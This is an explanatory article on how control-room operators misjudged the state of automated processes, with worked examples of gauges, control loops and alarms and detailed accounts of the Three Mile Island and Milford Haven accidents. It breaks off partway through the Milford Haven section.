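# Refinery and chemical plant accidents in which operators misread the state of automated processes

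## How do operators know what is happening inside an automated plant?

Refineries, chemical works and power stations handle liquids and gases in closed steel vessels and pipes, mostly under automatic control. A board operator runs one or more process units from screens in a control room. Outside operators work at the equipment and talk to the control room by radio. Neither can see inside a vessel under pressure, so both rely on instruments. At Three Mile Island (1979), Milford Haven (1994), Texas City (2005) and Toledo (2022), people in the control room misunderstood the state of the process and acted sensibly given what they believed.

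The plant state is the actual levels, flows, pressures, temperatures and valve positions, whatever the instruments show. The operator's mental model is a working picture of that state and of how the plant will respond to an action. The model also has to predict the near future. Guidance in *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), says operators should follow where the process stands, which way it is moving and how fast. In system safety engineer Nancy Leveson's theory, a gap between the model and the plant state is one source of accidents, according to the summary in Psych Safety's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*.

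### From the vessel to the screen and back

Suppose an upright drum is 5 metres tall and holds 100 cubic metres, so each metre of height holds 20 cubic metres. Liquid enters from another unit and leaves through a valve at the bottom. The plant's engineers want the level to stay at 3 metres, or 60 per cent.

Many level gauges do not measure level at all. A common type measures the pressure near the bottom of the vessel and the pressure near the top, and takes the difference. The weight of the liquid between the two connections produces that difference:

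Δp = ρgh

Here ρ is the density of the liquid, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height of liquid above the lower connection. The instrument calculates h by dividing the pressure difference by g and by a density that someone entered during calibration. The result is correct if the liquid in the drum has that density. If the liquid is 30 per cent lighter, the screen will show 2.1 metres when the actual height is 3 metres.

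Another type of gauge sends a radar pulse down a rod and times the echo from the liquid's surface, so density barely affects its reading. The fuel gas drum at Toledo had one gauge of each type. The CSB explains that the readings from such a pair match when the liquid is the expected one and differ when its density is different, so a mismatch can reveal that the wrong liquid is in the drum.

Gauges also cover a limited range. The distillation tower that overflowed at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, was 170 feet (52 metres) tall, and its level transmitter covered a 5-foot span within the bottom 9 feet, according to the CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). A short span is enough when the liquid stays near the bottom, as it should. But once liquid covers both connections of a pressure-difference gauge, h in the equation stops increasing. The reading then stays near the top of its scale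 however high the liquid climbs, and it falls if the liquid warms and becomes less dense.

From the transmitter the number goes to the distributed control system (DCS), the computer system that reads a plant's instruments, moves its valves and shows the operator readings and alarms. The DCS displays the level and also passes it to a controller, which compares it with the setpoint, the target value of 60 per cent. In its simplest form the controller follows a rule of this kind:

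valve opening = usual opening + K × (measured level − setpoint)

Suppose the valve is usually 40 per cent open and K is 2. If the measured level rises to 65 per cent, the controller signals the valve to open to 50 per cent, more liquid leaves and the level falls. Most real controllers add a term that builds up for as long as an error lasts, which brings the level all the way back to target. The sensor, controller and valve together form a control loop. A large plant has hundreds of these loops, and the board operator leaves most of them alone for most of a shift.

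The last link, from controller to valve, is easy to overlook. The controller sends the valve a command. If the valve sticks or loses the compressed air that moves it, the screen may still show "50 per cent open" because that is the position the controller commanded. A sensor on the valve stem would show whether the valve had moved. A flowmeter in the pipe would show whether anything was flowing, since the pipe may be blocked even if the valve is open. Without these instruments, the board operator infers the flow from the command.

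All of this describes automatic mode. In manual mode, the board operator chooses the valve opening and the controller stops adjusting it, although the level reading stays on the screen. Operators switch to manual when they distrust an instrument, or when the process is too far from its usual condition for the controller to regulate it. The CSB notes that starting up a unit takes much more manual control, and more judgement, than running it steadily.

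In manual mode, nothing corrects the level if the operator's attention is elsewhere. A less obvious weakness of automatic mode is that one faulty transmitter can mislead both the operator and the controller. At Texas City the same transmitter supplied both readings, which is a normal arrangement. If the gauge on the drum sticks at the target level of 60 per cent, the operator sees nothing wrong, and the controller, with an error of zero, holds the valve where it is. The loop looks steady even while the drum fills or empties.

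### Alarms, shutdown systems and relief valves

Nobody can watch several hundred readings at once, so the DCS raises an alarm when a reading crosses a limit. The Energy Institute's *Human factors briefing note no. 2* (2011) defines an alarm as a signal to the operator, usually a sound with a flashing light and a message, about a problem that needs attention and a response. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says every alarm should have a defined response and come early enough for the operator to carry it out.

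Alarms also carry a priority. *Alarm Priority*, a glossary entry from the equipment users' association EEMUA, defines this as a ranking by severity and response time. The ranking is useful only while high-priority alarms remain rare, and the control-system maker Emerson gives a target of about 80 per cent low, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high.

It also assumes that alarms arrive at a rate a person can follow. Vessels feed one another, so when one pump stops, the flow falls, the level drops in the next vessel, a temperature rises in the one after that, and each change sets off its own alarms. An alarm flood is a period with more alarms than one operator can handle. The usual threshold is more than 10 in 10 minutes. IChemE, the British chemical engineers' institution, considers the flood over when the rate drops below five in 10 minutes.

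An alarm is only as reliable as the measurement that triggers it. If the high-level alarm on the drum uses the same transmitter as the controller, and that transmitter sticks at a normal reading, the alarm won't sound. Designers therefore often add a separate switch at a fixed height. The Texas City tower had one alarm that used the transmitter reading and another triggered by a separate hardwired switch.

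Automatic devices back up the alarms and act without the operator. HSE describes a safety instrumented system as sensors and logic that detect a dangerous condition, and final elements, such as valves, that bring the plant to a safe state. On the drum, it might be a second level sensor, a small dedicated computer and a valve that shuts off the feed when the level reaches 90 per cent. HSE's *Control systems* distinguishes such a trip, which acts after a limit has been passed and should not normally reset itself, from an interlock, which prevents anyone from taking a dangerous action.

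A relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel is too high and lets fluid out. In many plants the fluid then flows through a large shared pipe to the flare drum, which removes any liquid, and the remaining gas burns at the flare, the flame at the top of a tall stack. Relief valves respond to pressure, not liquid level. The CSB notes that the relief valves on a tower at Toledo could protect it from bursting but could not keep liquid from overflowing into a connecting pipe.

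Engineers call the whole arrangement layers of protection. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511 1* (2017) reproduces the list of layers from the international standard IEC 61511. The list starts with process design and the basic control system, followed by alarms with operator supervision, safety instrumented systems, mechanical devices, and emergency response in the plant and the surrounding community.

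Layers of protection make an accident less likely because all of them must fail before it happens. For a control system not built to a safety standard, HSE accepts no claim better than one failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. It estimates that operators typically fail to respond correctly to one alarm in 10 in a well-designed system, and one in 100 at best. Suppose the drum's level loop fails dangerously once in 11 years, the operator fails one time in 10, and the safety instrumented system fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the drum overflows about once in 11,000 years.

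But if the loop failed because its transmitter stuck, and the alarm depends on that transmitter, the operator never gets the alarm and the figure drops to once in 1,100 years. If the safety instrumented system also relies on that transmitter, the figure drops to once in 11 years. HSE therefore wants protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the control system, including in their power supplies and maintenance procedures.

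The inputs to such calculations are rough. For relief valves, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) lists published failure probabilities from one in 10 to one in 100,000 and uses one in 100 for screening. The one-in-10 figure for operator failure is also a planning assumption, and it is hard to see how a single number could apply both on a quiet afternoon and during an alarm flood.

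### Three ways a picture goes wrong

A board operator can misjudge the state of the plant because an instrument gives a false reading. A gauge may be stuck or, less obviously, calibrated for a heavier liquid than the one in the drum. The operator may then reason correctly from the number on the screen and still be wrong about the level in the drum.

Operators sometimes misread accurate signals. For example, the screen correctly shows that the controller has commanded the outlet valve to shut, and the operator assumes the valve is shut. Or the flow out of the drum falls because the valve has jammed, and the operator attributes the drop to the upstream unit, which they know has been running slowly. Such misreadings tend to be reasonable, because the operator usually chooses an explanation that was right the last time.

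In other cases the instruments give an accurate and clear enough sign of the problem, but nobody notices it. It may be on a screen the operator does not have open or far down a list of alarms, or it may be a slow drift in a number that looks normal at every glance.

Almost every instrument measures one thing and reports another, so we need a rule for distinguishing false signals from misread ones. A sensible rule is to call a signal false when the value shown is wrong for the quantity named on its label. If the screen gives the level as 2.1 metres when the liquid stands at 3, the signal is false, even though the pressure difference used to calculate it is accurate. If the screen shows a commanded valve position and labels it as a command, the signal is true, and an operator who takes it for the actual position has misread it. If the same number is labelled "valve position", the signal is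 false whenever the valve sticks.

One episode can involve more than one of these faults. For example, a stuck gauge gives a false signal, and nobody compares the two working flowmeters, whose readings would show that the gauge is wrong.

### Checking a gauge by material balance

The comparison that would expose the gauge is a material balance. It sets what enters a unit against what leaves it, and the difference is accumulating inside. The CSB describes it as a method for times when flows may be out of balance or the level is in doubt, and counts the start-up of a unit among them. For a liquid of constant density,

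rate of accumulation = flow in − flow out

time until full = free volume ÷ rate of accumulation

Through the morning, the drum contains 60 cubic metres of liquid, with 30 flowing in and 30 flowing out each hour. At some point the gauge sticks at 60 per cent, which has no visible effect because the level is in fact 60 per cent. At noon the unit upstream raises its flow to 50 cubic metres an hour. A working gauge would now show the level rising by a metre an hour, and the controller would open the outlet valve further. Because the stuck gauge shows no change, the valve doesn't move and the outflow stays at 30. The drum gains 20 cubic metres an hour and has room for 40, so it is full at two o'clock.

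| Time | Level on the screen | Contents by material balance |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 60% | 60 m³ |
| 12:30 | 60% | 70 m³ |
| 13:00 | 60% | 80 m³ |
| 13:30 | 60% | 90 m³ |
| 14:00 | 60% | 100 m³ (full) |

Flowmeters have errors too, but small ones do not explain the gauge's reading. If each meter may be off by 2 per cent, the true gain is between 18.4 and 21.6 cubic metres an hour, and the drum fills between 1:51 and 2:10 p.m.

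The balance does not show which instrument is wrong, or whether any is. The level gauge may be stuck. The inflow meter may be reading far too high, in which case the drum is fine. Or 20 cubic metres an hour may be leaving by a route without a meter, such as an open drain or a leak. An outside operator can check the sight glass, a window or tube on the side of the vessel that shows the liquid directly, but a glass completely full of clear liquid has no visible liquid line and can look empty.

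The sum also needs a starting volume from a time when the gauge was still reliable, and it has to include everything that enters or leaves, vapour as well as liquid. This is harder during start-up, because liquid that has gone in and not come out may be filling empty pipes and other vessels, as is normal. The operator therefore has to know how much the whole system usually takes up before the outflow begins.

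The arithmetic is easy, but someone has to think of doing it while the level reading looks normal, and the time to act on the answer is running out. An operator who works it out at half past twelve has an hour and a half to cut the feed or open the outlet, but one who works it out at half past one has only thirty minutes.

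## Why did the operators at Three Mile Island believe the reactor had too much water?

On 28 March 1979, operators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, cut the flow of emergency water to a reactor that was losing coolant through a stuck-open valve. They judged from the level gauge of one tank, the pressurizer, that the system was about to overfill. That tank was indeed filling up, but the reactor connected to it was running short of water.

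President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, which reported in October 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its own Special Inquiry Group under the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, which hired the Essex Corporation to study the control room. The Essex study, *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 1980), used a full-scale mock-up of the panels built from 280 photographs. The crew on duty that morning then walked through what they had done in the first 150 minutes.

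### The reactor and its pressurizer

In a pressurized-water reactor, pumps circulate water through a closed circuit called the primary loop. The water absorbs heat from the fuel in the core, then transfers it through thin tube walls in the steam generators to a separate supply of water, the feedwater. The feedwater boils, and its steam drives the turbine. A pressure of about 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi), or 149 bar, keeps the water in the primary loop liquid even though it is far hotter than 100°C.

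The pressurizer is a tall tank joined to the loop by a pipe at its base, with water in its lower part and steam in its upper part. When the loop water warms and expands, some of it moves into the tank and compresses the steam, so the pressure rises gently. In normal operation, the rest of the primary system is full of liquid, so operators can judge the total amount of water from the level in the pressurizer. At Unit 2, where the accident happened, they had no other way to judge it, because no gauge measured the water level in the core.

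The pilot-operated relief valve sits on top of the pressurizer. It should open when the pressure reaches 2,255 psi and close again at 2,205, and it discharges through a drain pipe into a tank on the floor of the containment building, the thick-walled structure around the reactor. Operators can shut a block valve between the pressurizer and the relief valve if the relief valve sticks open. If the pressure falls to 1,640 psi, high-pressure injection starts automatically, and its pumps push about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute into the loop. Its main purpose is to replace water lost through a leak, which nuclear engineers call a loss-of-coolant accident.

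### The first eight minutes

The accident began in the feedwater system at about 4 a.m., with the reactor at 97 per cent power. A crew was using air and water to clear a clogged line at one of the polishers, the machines that purify the feedwater. Water probably leaked into the compressed air that moved the polishers' valves, and the valves shut. The feedwater pumps lost their supply and tripped (stopped automatically), and the turbine tripped almost at once.

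Without feedwater to carry the heat away, the water in the loop warmed and expanded, raising the pressure until the relief valve opened as designed. Eight seconds into the accident, the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the nuclear reaction. The fuel still gave off about 6 per cent of its earlier heat because radioactive material in it kept decaying. The pressure fell, and at 13 seconds it was low enough that the relief valve should have closed. The valve stayed open, but its light on the control panel went out.

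Meanwhile three emergency feedwater pumps had started. An operator saw that they were running, but a closed valve in each of the two lines kept the water from reaching the steam generators. A yellow maintenance tag covered the light for one of these valves, and nobody knows why he missed the light for the other. As Malone and colleagues point out, he had little reason to look, since both valves normally stay open. The President's Commission thought workers might have left them closed after a test two days earlier, and it found that crews did not systematically check valve positions at shift changes. The steam generators boiled dry in less than two minutes. At about eight minutes an operator found the closed valves and opened them. The delay had little effect on the outcome, but it distracted the crew while the more serious fault went unnoticed.

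The pressurizer level dipped as the loop cooled, then began to climb within the first minute. At two minutes the pressure had fallen to 1,640 psi, and high-pressure injection started. The level kept climbing, and by three and a half minutes it had passed its usual upper limit of 260 inches on a 400-inch scale. About a minute later the operators shut down one injection pump and throttled the flow from the other. They also increased the flow through the let-down line, which drains water from the loop.

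The operators cut water injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged if they had left injection running, even with the relief valve stuck open.

### A light that followed the command

An electrical signal opened the relief valve, which was supposed to close when the signal stopped. A single red light on the panel was lit only while the signal was on, and no sensor measured whether the valve had moved. When the light went out at 13 seconds, it correctly showed that the signal had stopped, and the operators concluded that the valve was shut.

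The operators had good reason to take the dark light to mean that the relief valve was closed, because the label beside it read "Light on – RC-RV2 open" (RC-RV2 was the valve's code). But the light showed only the command sent to the valve, so it gave a false signal once the valve stuck. Malone and colleagues compared the light with a US military design standard of the time. Under that standard, a light going out should never mean that an action is complete, and a display should change only when the equipment does, not merely when a command is sent. Most indicator lights on the panels also had a single bulb that could not be tested, so a dark light could have been a dead bulb.

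The light was installed after an incident at the same unit a year earlier, in which the relief valve had also stuck open. But because of how it was wired, the light could not show whether the valve had stuck open again. The drain pipe had no flowmeter, so the crew could only infer the flow from the pipe's temperature.

### Why the level rose while the reactor lost water

At first, the water level in the pressurizer rose because, within a minute, the pumps were adding water faster than the relief valve was releasing it. Then the steam generators boiled dry, and the loop water warmed and expanded into the pressurizer. The relief valve was also at the top of the pressurizer, so the escaping steam weakened the steam cushion that normally held the water down.

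The largest effect began about five and a half minutes into the accident. Water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure is lower, and by then the pressure had fallen so far that the hot water in the loop started to boil. At about 1,000 psi, steam takes up some 20 times as much room as the water it came from. The bubbles pushed liquid out of the reactor and its pipes, and much of this liquid moved into the pressurizer. If the rest of the system has a fixed volume, then

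water in pressurizer = total liquid − volume of the rest of the system + steam in the rest of the system

When there is no steam outside the pressurizer, its water level follows the total amount of water in the system. Once water in the loop boils, the level can rise even as the total falls. Suppose the loop and reactor have a volume of 300 cubic metres and are full of water, and the pressurizer has a volume of 40 and contains 24 cubic metres of water, so its gauge reads 60 per cent. The system then loses 30 cubic metres of water, leaving 294, and steam fills 42 cubic metres of the loop. The loop and reactor now hold 258 cubic metres of water, and the other 36 are in the pressurizer. Its gauge, the only water level indicator on the panel, reads 90 per cent, although the system has lost more water than the pressurizer held at the start.

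In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons (121,000 litres) of water left through the relief valve and the let-down line, an average of 320 gallons a minute. This was more than a third of what the primary system could hold. Injection was below 100 gallons a minute for most of that time, so the system had a net loss of more than 200 gallons a minute. Because the relief valve's discharge had no meter, the crew could not complete a material balance.

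The panels had enough information for operators to tell that the water was boiling. Between about 20 and 60 minutes into the accident, the loop was at roughly 1,015 psi and 550°F (288°C), and water at that pressure boils at almost exactly that temperature. An operator could have found this by looking up the pressure in a table of boiling points. But no display compared the water's temperature with its boiling point, and the operators had no specific training on the dangers of boiling in the core.

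### Why the operators feared a full pressurizer

If water fills the pressurizer completely, which operators call "going solid", no steam cushion remains. Liquid water hardly compresses, so a small addition of water or heat can then raise the pressure sharply and perhaps damage the system. The unit's technical specifications forbade going solid except during pressure tests, and instructors stressed this heavily. Edward Frederick, the operator who cut back the injection, later testified that the fast-rising level had convinced him that the flow was excessive and the system would soon be solid.

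Instructors had also taught the crew that water in the pressurizer meant water over the core. This is true as long as nothing outside the pressurizer is boiling. The emergency procedure for a loss of coolant listed falling pressure and falling pressurizer level as symptoms. A leak almost anywhere in the loop produces both, but a leak at the top of the pressurizer lowers the pressure and raises the level. The operators therefore saw the pressure fall and the level rise, a combination that no procedure covered.

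The falling pressure also had possible explanations other than a leak. Malone and colleagues report that the operators attributed it to the loss of the steam bubble in the pressurizer, which they had never experienced on the training simulator. Pressure had sometimes dropped below 1,640 psi after earlier turbine trips, so the automatic start of injection did not in itself suggest a leak. In training, operators had become used to bypassing the emergency system soon after such a trip, partly to keep it from putting sodium hydroxide into the reactor.

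A written rule on when to reduce injection might have overcome these habits, but the procedure did not contain one. A training official at Metropolitan Edison (Met Ed), the utility that ran the plant, confirmed under oath that there was no such rule. He agreed that operators without specific guidance would fall back on what they had learned about controlling the pressurizer level.

The evidence the crew had did not support their conclusion that the reactor had too much water. After injection started, the pressure kept falling while the coolant temperature held steady, a combination that pointed to a leak. Operators had to understand why it did, and such knowledge is best acquired in simulator practice, which took up only 5 per cent of training time. The training programme met every government requirement, and the crew was not weak. The shift supervisor had the highest score of all the unit's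 operators in that year's requalification examination.

### The signs of a leak

The most direct sign that the relief valve was open was the temperature of the drain pipe below it. Under one emergency procedure, a pipe temperature of 200°F (93°C) indicated an open relief valve. Another required operators to shut the block valve at 130°F (54°C). But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, and the President's Commission found that the pipe had been well above 130°F for weeks without anyone shutting the block valve. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, testified that he remembered earlier readings just over 200°F. He recalled readings of about 230°F on the morning of the accident, when the recorded temperature reached 285°F (141°C).

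Zewe had a second explanation for the heat. The relief valve had opened once, in the first seconds, so the pipe should be hot and would need time to cool. This was reasonable for a while, but the crew had no guidance on how long the cooling should take. They also had no guidance on a more useful check, which was to compare the pipe with those from the pressurizer's other relief valves, the code safety valves. Those pipes were at about 220°F, some 60 degrees cooler than the pipe from the stuck valve. A reading above the limit was the operators' simplest warning, but it no longer stood out because they had tolerated a known leak for weeks.

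According to the plant's own procedure, high pressure and temperature in the tank that collected the relief valve's discharge were among the main symptoms of a failed valve. But the tank's gauges were out of sight on a panel outside the main operating area, and an operator controlling equipment by hand would have had to leave his post to read them. The panel had no chart recorder, so anyone who went to look saw only the current values and could not tell whether they were rising. At 4:15 a.m. a disc designed to burst under excess pressure gave way, and the tank's contents spilled onto the containment floor.

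By then an alarm had signalled high water in the containment sump, the pit where leaked water collects. The temperature and pressure inside the building also rose, and the operators turned on its coolers and fans. Frederick took a call about the sump, checked the computer and found more than six feet (1.8 metres) of water in it. He recommended stopping the sump pumps because he did not know where the water came from and did not want to pump possibly radioactive water out of the building. The crew responded carefully to these signs but did not connect them with a valve they believed was shut.

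Later the operators suspected another source of the water in the containment building, a broken tube in one of the two steam generators, because that generator's water level kept rising after they had shut its control valves. At about 87 minutes they isolated the generator, and the pressure in the containment building dropped slightly. This seemed to confirm their theory, but the stuck relief valve had caused both the water and the pressure in the building.

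Other faults took up the crew's attention. For most of the first hour, the supervisor and one of the two control-room operators were dealing with the steam generators and with a vessel under the turbine that collects condensed steam. The vessel was in danger of flooding and stopping several pumps, and they couldn't drain it because a valve had failed. Malone and colleagues add that the crew had had more trouble in the past with the feedwater and steam side of the plant than with the primary loop, and tended to check the feedwater and steam side first.

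Two other measurements showed signs of steam bubbles in the loop. At 4:20 a.m., instruments near the core counted more neutrons than normal because steam was displacing water that would have blocked them. Coolant samples contained 700 parts per million of boron, and later 400 to 500, while the water going in contained more than 1,000. Boron mostly stays behind when water boils, so condensed steam in a sample would dilute it. Operators could interpret either result correctly only if they considered that the loop might be boiling.

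The main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping a mixture of steam and water. The crew correctly treated the shaking as a danger to the pumps. Operating limits required them to stop the pumps, but they hesitated because the reactor still needed cooling. They stopped two at 5:14 a.m. and the other two at 5:41, hoping that natural circulation, in which hot water rises and cooler water sinks, would keep the water moving. Steam in the loop prevented this, and the crew had no specific training in the conditions natural circulation requires. With the pumps off and water still escaping, the top of the core became uncovered and overheated.

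### Alarms that were always on

More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes, roughly ten times the present threshold for an alarm flood. The control room had about 750 alarm lights, known as annunciators, and operators could not tell urgent alarms from trivial ones by colour, position or sound. Craig Faust, the other operator on duty, testified that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it gave him no useful information.

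A shift supervisor told investigators that he had never seen fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room. With so many normally lit, an operator could notice a new alarm only by remembering which were already on or by seeing it start to flash. The computer that printed alarms in order could have helped the crew reconstruct events, but it fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed, losing some of the record.

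The control room's problems were known before the accident. According to the President's Commission, Burns and Roe, which designed theró​om, recognised the danger of too many alarms during the design but never resolved it. A control-room operator complained to his superiors about the room after an incident in April 1978, but the utility took no corrective action.

The layout made other mistakes more likely. The controls for the two steam generators were in no consistent order, with generator A's valves above B's in one pair and below them in another. About 94 minutes into the accident, an operator increased the feedwater to the steam generator that the crew had isolated, and the one still in use boiled dry. Malone and colleagues argue that he probably turned the wrong control. They found reports of similar weaknesses at other plants of the period, but Calvert Cliffs and Oconee, two plants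 of the same age that they visited, had better arrangements. So the designers of Unit 2 could have done better with what was known at the time.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

Almost the same events had occurred eighteen months earlier, in September 1977, at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio whose reactor, like Three Mile Island's, came from Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, the pressure fell and the pressurizer level rose. The operators cut back high-pressure injection, apparently because of the rising level. However, they shut the block valve after about 20 minutes, and the incident caused no serious damage. The reactor had been running at only 9 per cent power, so its fuel gave off far less heat than it would have at full power.

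At Davis-Besse, different people with the same kind of reactor made the same inference from the same two readings, which is strong evidence that the error did not depend on one crew. The incident also gave the industry a chance to correct the training, and several engineers tried to. One at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in an internal memorandum that, had the reactor been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have become uncovered. Thirteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at the company asked for clearer instructions to operators. An NRC official pointed out the likely operator error in January 1978. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, analysed the combination of rising level and falling pressure. His report reached Babcock & Wilcox in April 1978, and the company took nine months to respond.

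Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before March 1979, but neither the company nor the NRC passed the lesson on to the utilities. Babcock & Wilcox did not tell its customers about the failures or stress them in its training courses. Operators who knew about them would have had more reason to doubt that a dark indicator light meant the valve was closed.

A notice might have been slow to reach the operators at Three Mile Island. The President's Commission found that technical analysts without a nuclear background screened reports from other plants, and that the reports could take months to reach the right people. The member of the training department who reviewed them often left them for several more months, and operators attended only one two-hour class a year on the subject. The commission still judged that the 13-month-old warning could have prevented the accident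 if the company had heeded it. That seems right if the warning had led to a new written instruction on when to reduce injection, but a report circulated only for information would probably have done less.

### How the crew found the leak

George Kunder, the unit's head of technical support, reached the control room at about 4:45 a.m. He expected a routine turbine trip but found the pressurizer level at the top of its range and the pressure low. He had never seen that combination and recognised that something was very unusual, but he did not find the cause.

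Shortly after 6 a.m. Kunder joined a telephone conference with two managers and Leland Rogers, the Babcock & Wilcox representative at the site. Rogers later testified that he asked whether the block valve was shut, and that Kunder sent someone to find out. The answer was yes. The operators shut the valve at 6:22 a.m., 2 hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve opened. Malone and colleagues' chronology puts the closure about four minutes earlier.

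It is unclear who deserves credit for closing the valve. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it, but also that the crew closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to try. Malone and colleagues write that people in the control room finally compared the temperature of the relief valve's drain pipe with those of the safety valves and suspected a leak. They note that the people who worked out that the valve was open were new to the problem and had not spent weeks getting used to a hot pipe.

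The pressure in the containment building immediately dropped and the pressure in the loop began to rise, which confirmed that the relief valve had been open. Closing the valve stopped the loss of water but did not replace what had been lost, and the pressurizer gauge still did not show that any was missing. For reasons nobody has explained, the crew did not restart full injection for almost another hour. By 6:48 a.m. as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot (3.7-metre) core may have been out of the water. The operators turned injection back on at about 7:20 a.m. and cut it back again after 18 minutes.

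## Why did a shut valve go unrecognized for over four hours at Milford Haven?

On 24 July 1994, a valve below a distillation column stuck shut at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven in Wales. It should have opened at about 8:50 a.m., and signals in the control room showed that it had. For the next four and a half hours, liquid flowed into the column and could not drain out. The column overflowed through its relief system into a flare pipe that was not built to carry liquid. The pipe broke, and the escaping hydrocarbons exploded at 1:23 p.m.

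HSE investigated the accident and published a full report in 1997. Its short account, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, attributes the explosion to a combination of failures in management, equipment and control systems during a process upset.

### A storm and one unit left running

The refinery's fluidised catalytic cracking unit (FCCU) used a hot powdered catalyst to break heavy gas oil into lighter hydrocarbons, mainly for fuels. A large column then separated the products. The lightest products left the top of the column as vapour and went to the wet gas compressor, which raised the pressure so that much of the vapour could condense. The liquid then passed through three more columns. The deethaniser removed ethane and lighter gases, the debutaniser removed propane and butane, and the naphtha splitter divided the heavier liquid that remained.

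Valve A controlled the flow from the deethaniser to the debutaniser. Valve B (plant number FV 436) controlled the flow from the bottom of the debutaniser to the naphtha splitter. The unit used its gas oils to carry heat between parts of the process. This saved energy but meant that a disturbance in one place could upset several others.

A thunderstorm passed over the refinery between 7:20 and 9:00 a.m. According to the accident database of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lightning cut the power for 0.4 seconds and caused further dips, which repeatedly stopped pumps and coolers. Safety valves on the crude oil column opened, and lightning ignited the vapour they released. The crew shut down the crude distillation unit because of the fire, and during the morning they also shut down every Pembroke Cracking Company process unit except the FCCU. The FCCU did not rely solely on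 the crude unit because it also took gas oil from Gulf Oil's refinery across the waterway.

The FCCU lost its gas oil feed at 7:47 and had it back by 8:00. Two more power interruptions followed at 8:27 and 8:29. By the time valve B failed, the operators had been dealing with disturbances for about an hour, which gave them an obvious explanation for almost any odd reading.

### How the debutaniser filled

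The upset interrupted the flow of liquid to the deethaniser. As the level there fell, the control system shut valve A to keep the column from emptying. This cut off the debutaniser's feed, so valve B shut for the same reason. Both valves worked as designed, but the liquid trapped in the debutaniser was still being heated, and the pressure rose until the column vented to the flare system for the first time.

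When flow to the deethaniser returned, its level recovered and valve A opened. Liquid ran into the debutaniser again, and the control system commanded valve B to open, but it stayed shut. The debutaniser began to fill, and the naphtha splitter, which was receiving nothing, began to empty.

As the debutaniser filled, its pressure rose and it vented a second time. The operators saw the high pressure and opened another valve to let the column's contents flow back towards the wet gas compressor. This partly relieved the debutaniser, but liquid collected in a drum between the compressor's stages. The drum catches liquid before it can damage the compressor, and when its level became too high, the compressor tripped.

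The compressor had been taking vapour from the front of the unit. When it stopped, that vapour had to go to the flare, along with whatever the debutaniser was releasing. The crew had to empty the compressor's drum before restarting it, so they drained the liquid into the flare system through a temporary connection. Once the compressor was running, it again supplied material to the columns downstream, but the debutaniser still had no outlet at the bottom. The debutaniser vented for a third time, and the compressor tripped again.

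Each of these actions dealt with a real problem in one vessel. The operators lowered the pressure in the debutaniser by sending material to the compressor, and they cleared the compressor by sending liquid to the flare drum. A material balance around all the vessels shows that none of this could work, because moving liquid between them changed neither the amount entering the unit nor the amount leaving it. Restarting the compressor worsened the accumulation by increasing the amount entering the columns. The operators could have stopped the accumulation by getting valve B open, finding another way to drain the column or cutting the feed. They had little reason to try the first two while they believed the column was draining.

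The flare drum eventually held more liquid than its designers had allowed for, and gas rushing through it carried liquid into the outlet pipe. The pipe broke at a corroded 30-inch (750-millimetre) elbow, according to *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture* by the refining consultant Peter Marsh (2020). About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped in pulses. About 30 seconds after the break, a heater roughly 110 metres away ignited the cloud.

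The explosion injured 26 people, none seriously. It happened on a Sunday, when few people were on the site. Power interruptions had knocked out the air conditioning controls, so the control room door was open, and the explosion damaged the inside of the room. The explosion had also disabled the flare system, so the safest way to get rid of the remaining hydrocarbons was to let them burn. The fires lasted until Tuesday evening.

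### Level control with no answer to a blocked outlet

Each vessel had the same kind of level control as the simple drum described earlier. No loop at Milford Haven regulated the flow into a vessel according to the level inside it, so the scheme was safe only if the greatest possible outflow from each vessel always exceeded the greatest possible inflow. *Explosion et incendies Raffinerie Texaco*, from the Belgian government's Direction risques chimiques, analyses this weakness.

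With valve B stuck shut, no liquid could leave the bottom of the debutaniser, so any inflow would fill it. Even if the level gauge had been working, the controller could only have commanded valve B to open wider as the level rose, up to 100 per cent. Meanwhile, the deethaniser's controller was using valve A to hold the level in the deethaniser, so it passed liquid to the debutaniser regardless of how full the debutaniser was.

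Direction risques chimiques recommends a second control loop on the feed wherever the outflow cannot be guaranteed to exceed the inflow. At Milford Haven, a high level in the debutaniser would then have closed valve A. The deethaniser would have begun to fill, so another loop would have had to restrict its feed, and so on back through the unit until the plant slowed down or tripped. This would have reduced production but kept the liquid from reaching the flare drum.

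Such a loop also needs an accurate level reading. The debutaniser's reading was wrong, so a feed controller connected to the same gauge would have left valve A open. The column needed a separate level sensor, for the same reason HSE gives for keeping protective systems independent of ordinary controls.

Besides its DCS, the plant had an automatic shutdown system that covered the three areas the company had identified as critical to safety: the main reaction system, the wet gas compressor and the machinery that recovered power from the process. It did not cover the debutaniser. The debutaniser's relief valves kept it from bursting by sending its contents towards the flare. Tripping the compressor protected the machine but also increased the load on the flare. The flare drum was therefore more important than anyone seems to have appreciated.

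### Two false readings that agreed

Valve B was shut, but a flow reading beside it falsely indicated that liquid was passing through. This reading was arguably more persuasive than the relief-valve light at Three Mile Island because it appeared to measure the flow itself. An operator who doubted it would naturally have checked the level in the debutaniser, but that reading was also false and was consistent with a column draining normally.

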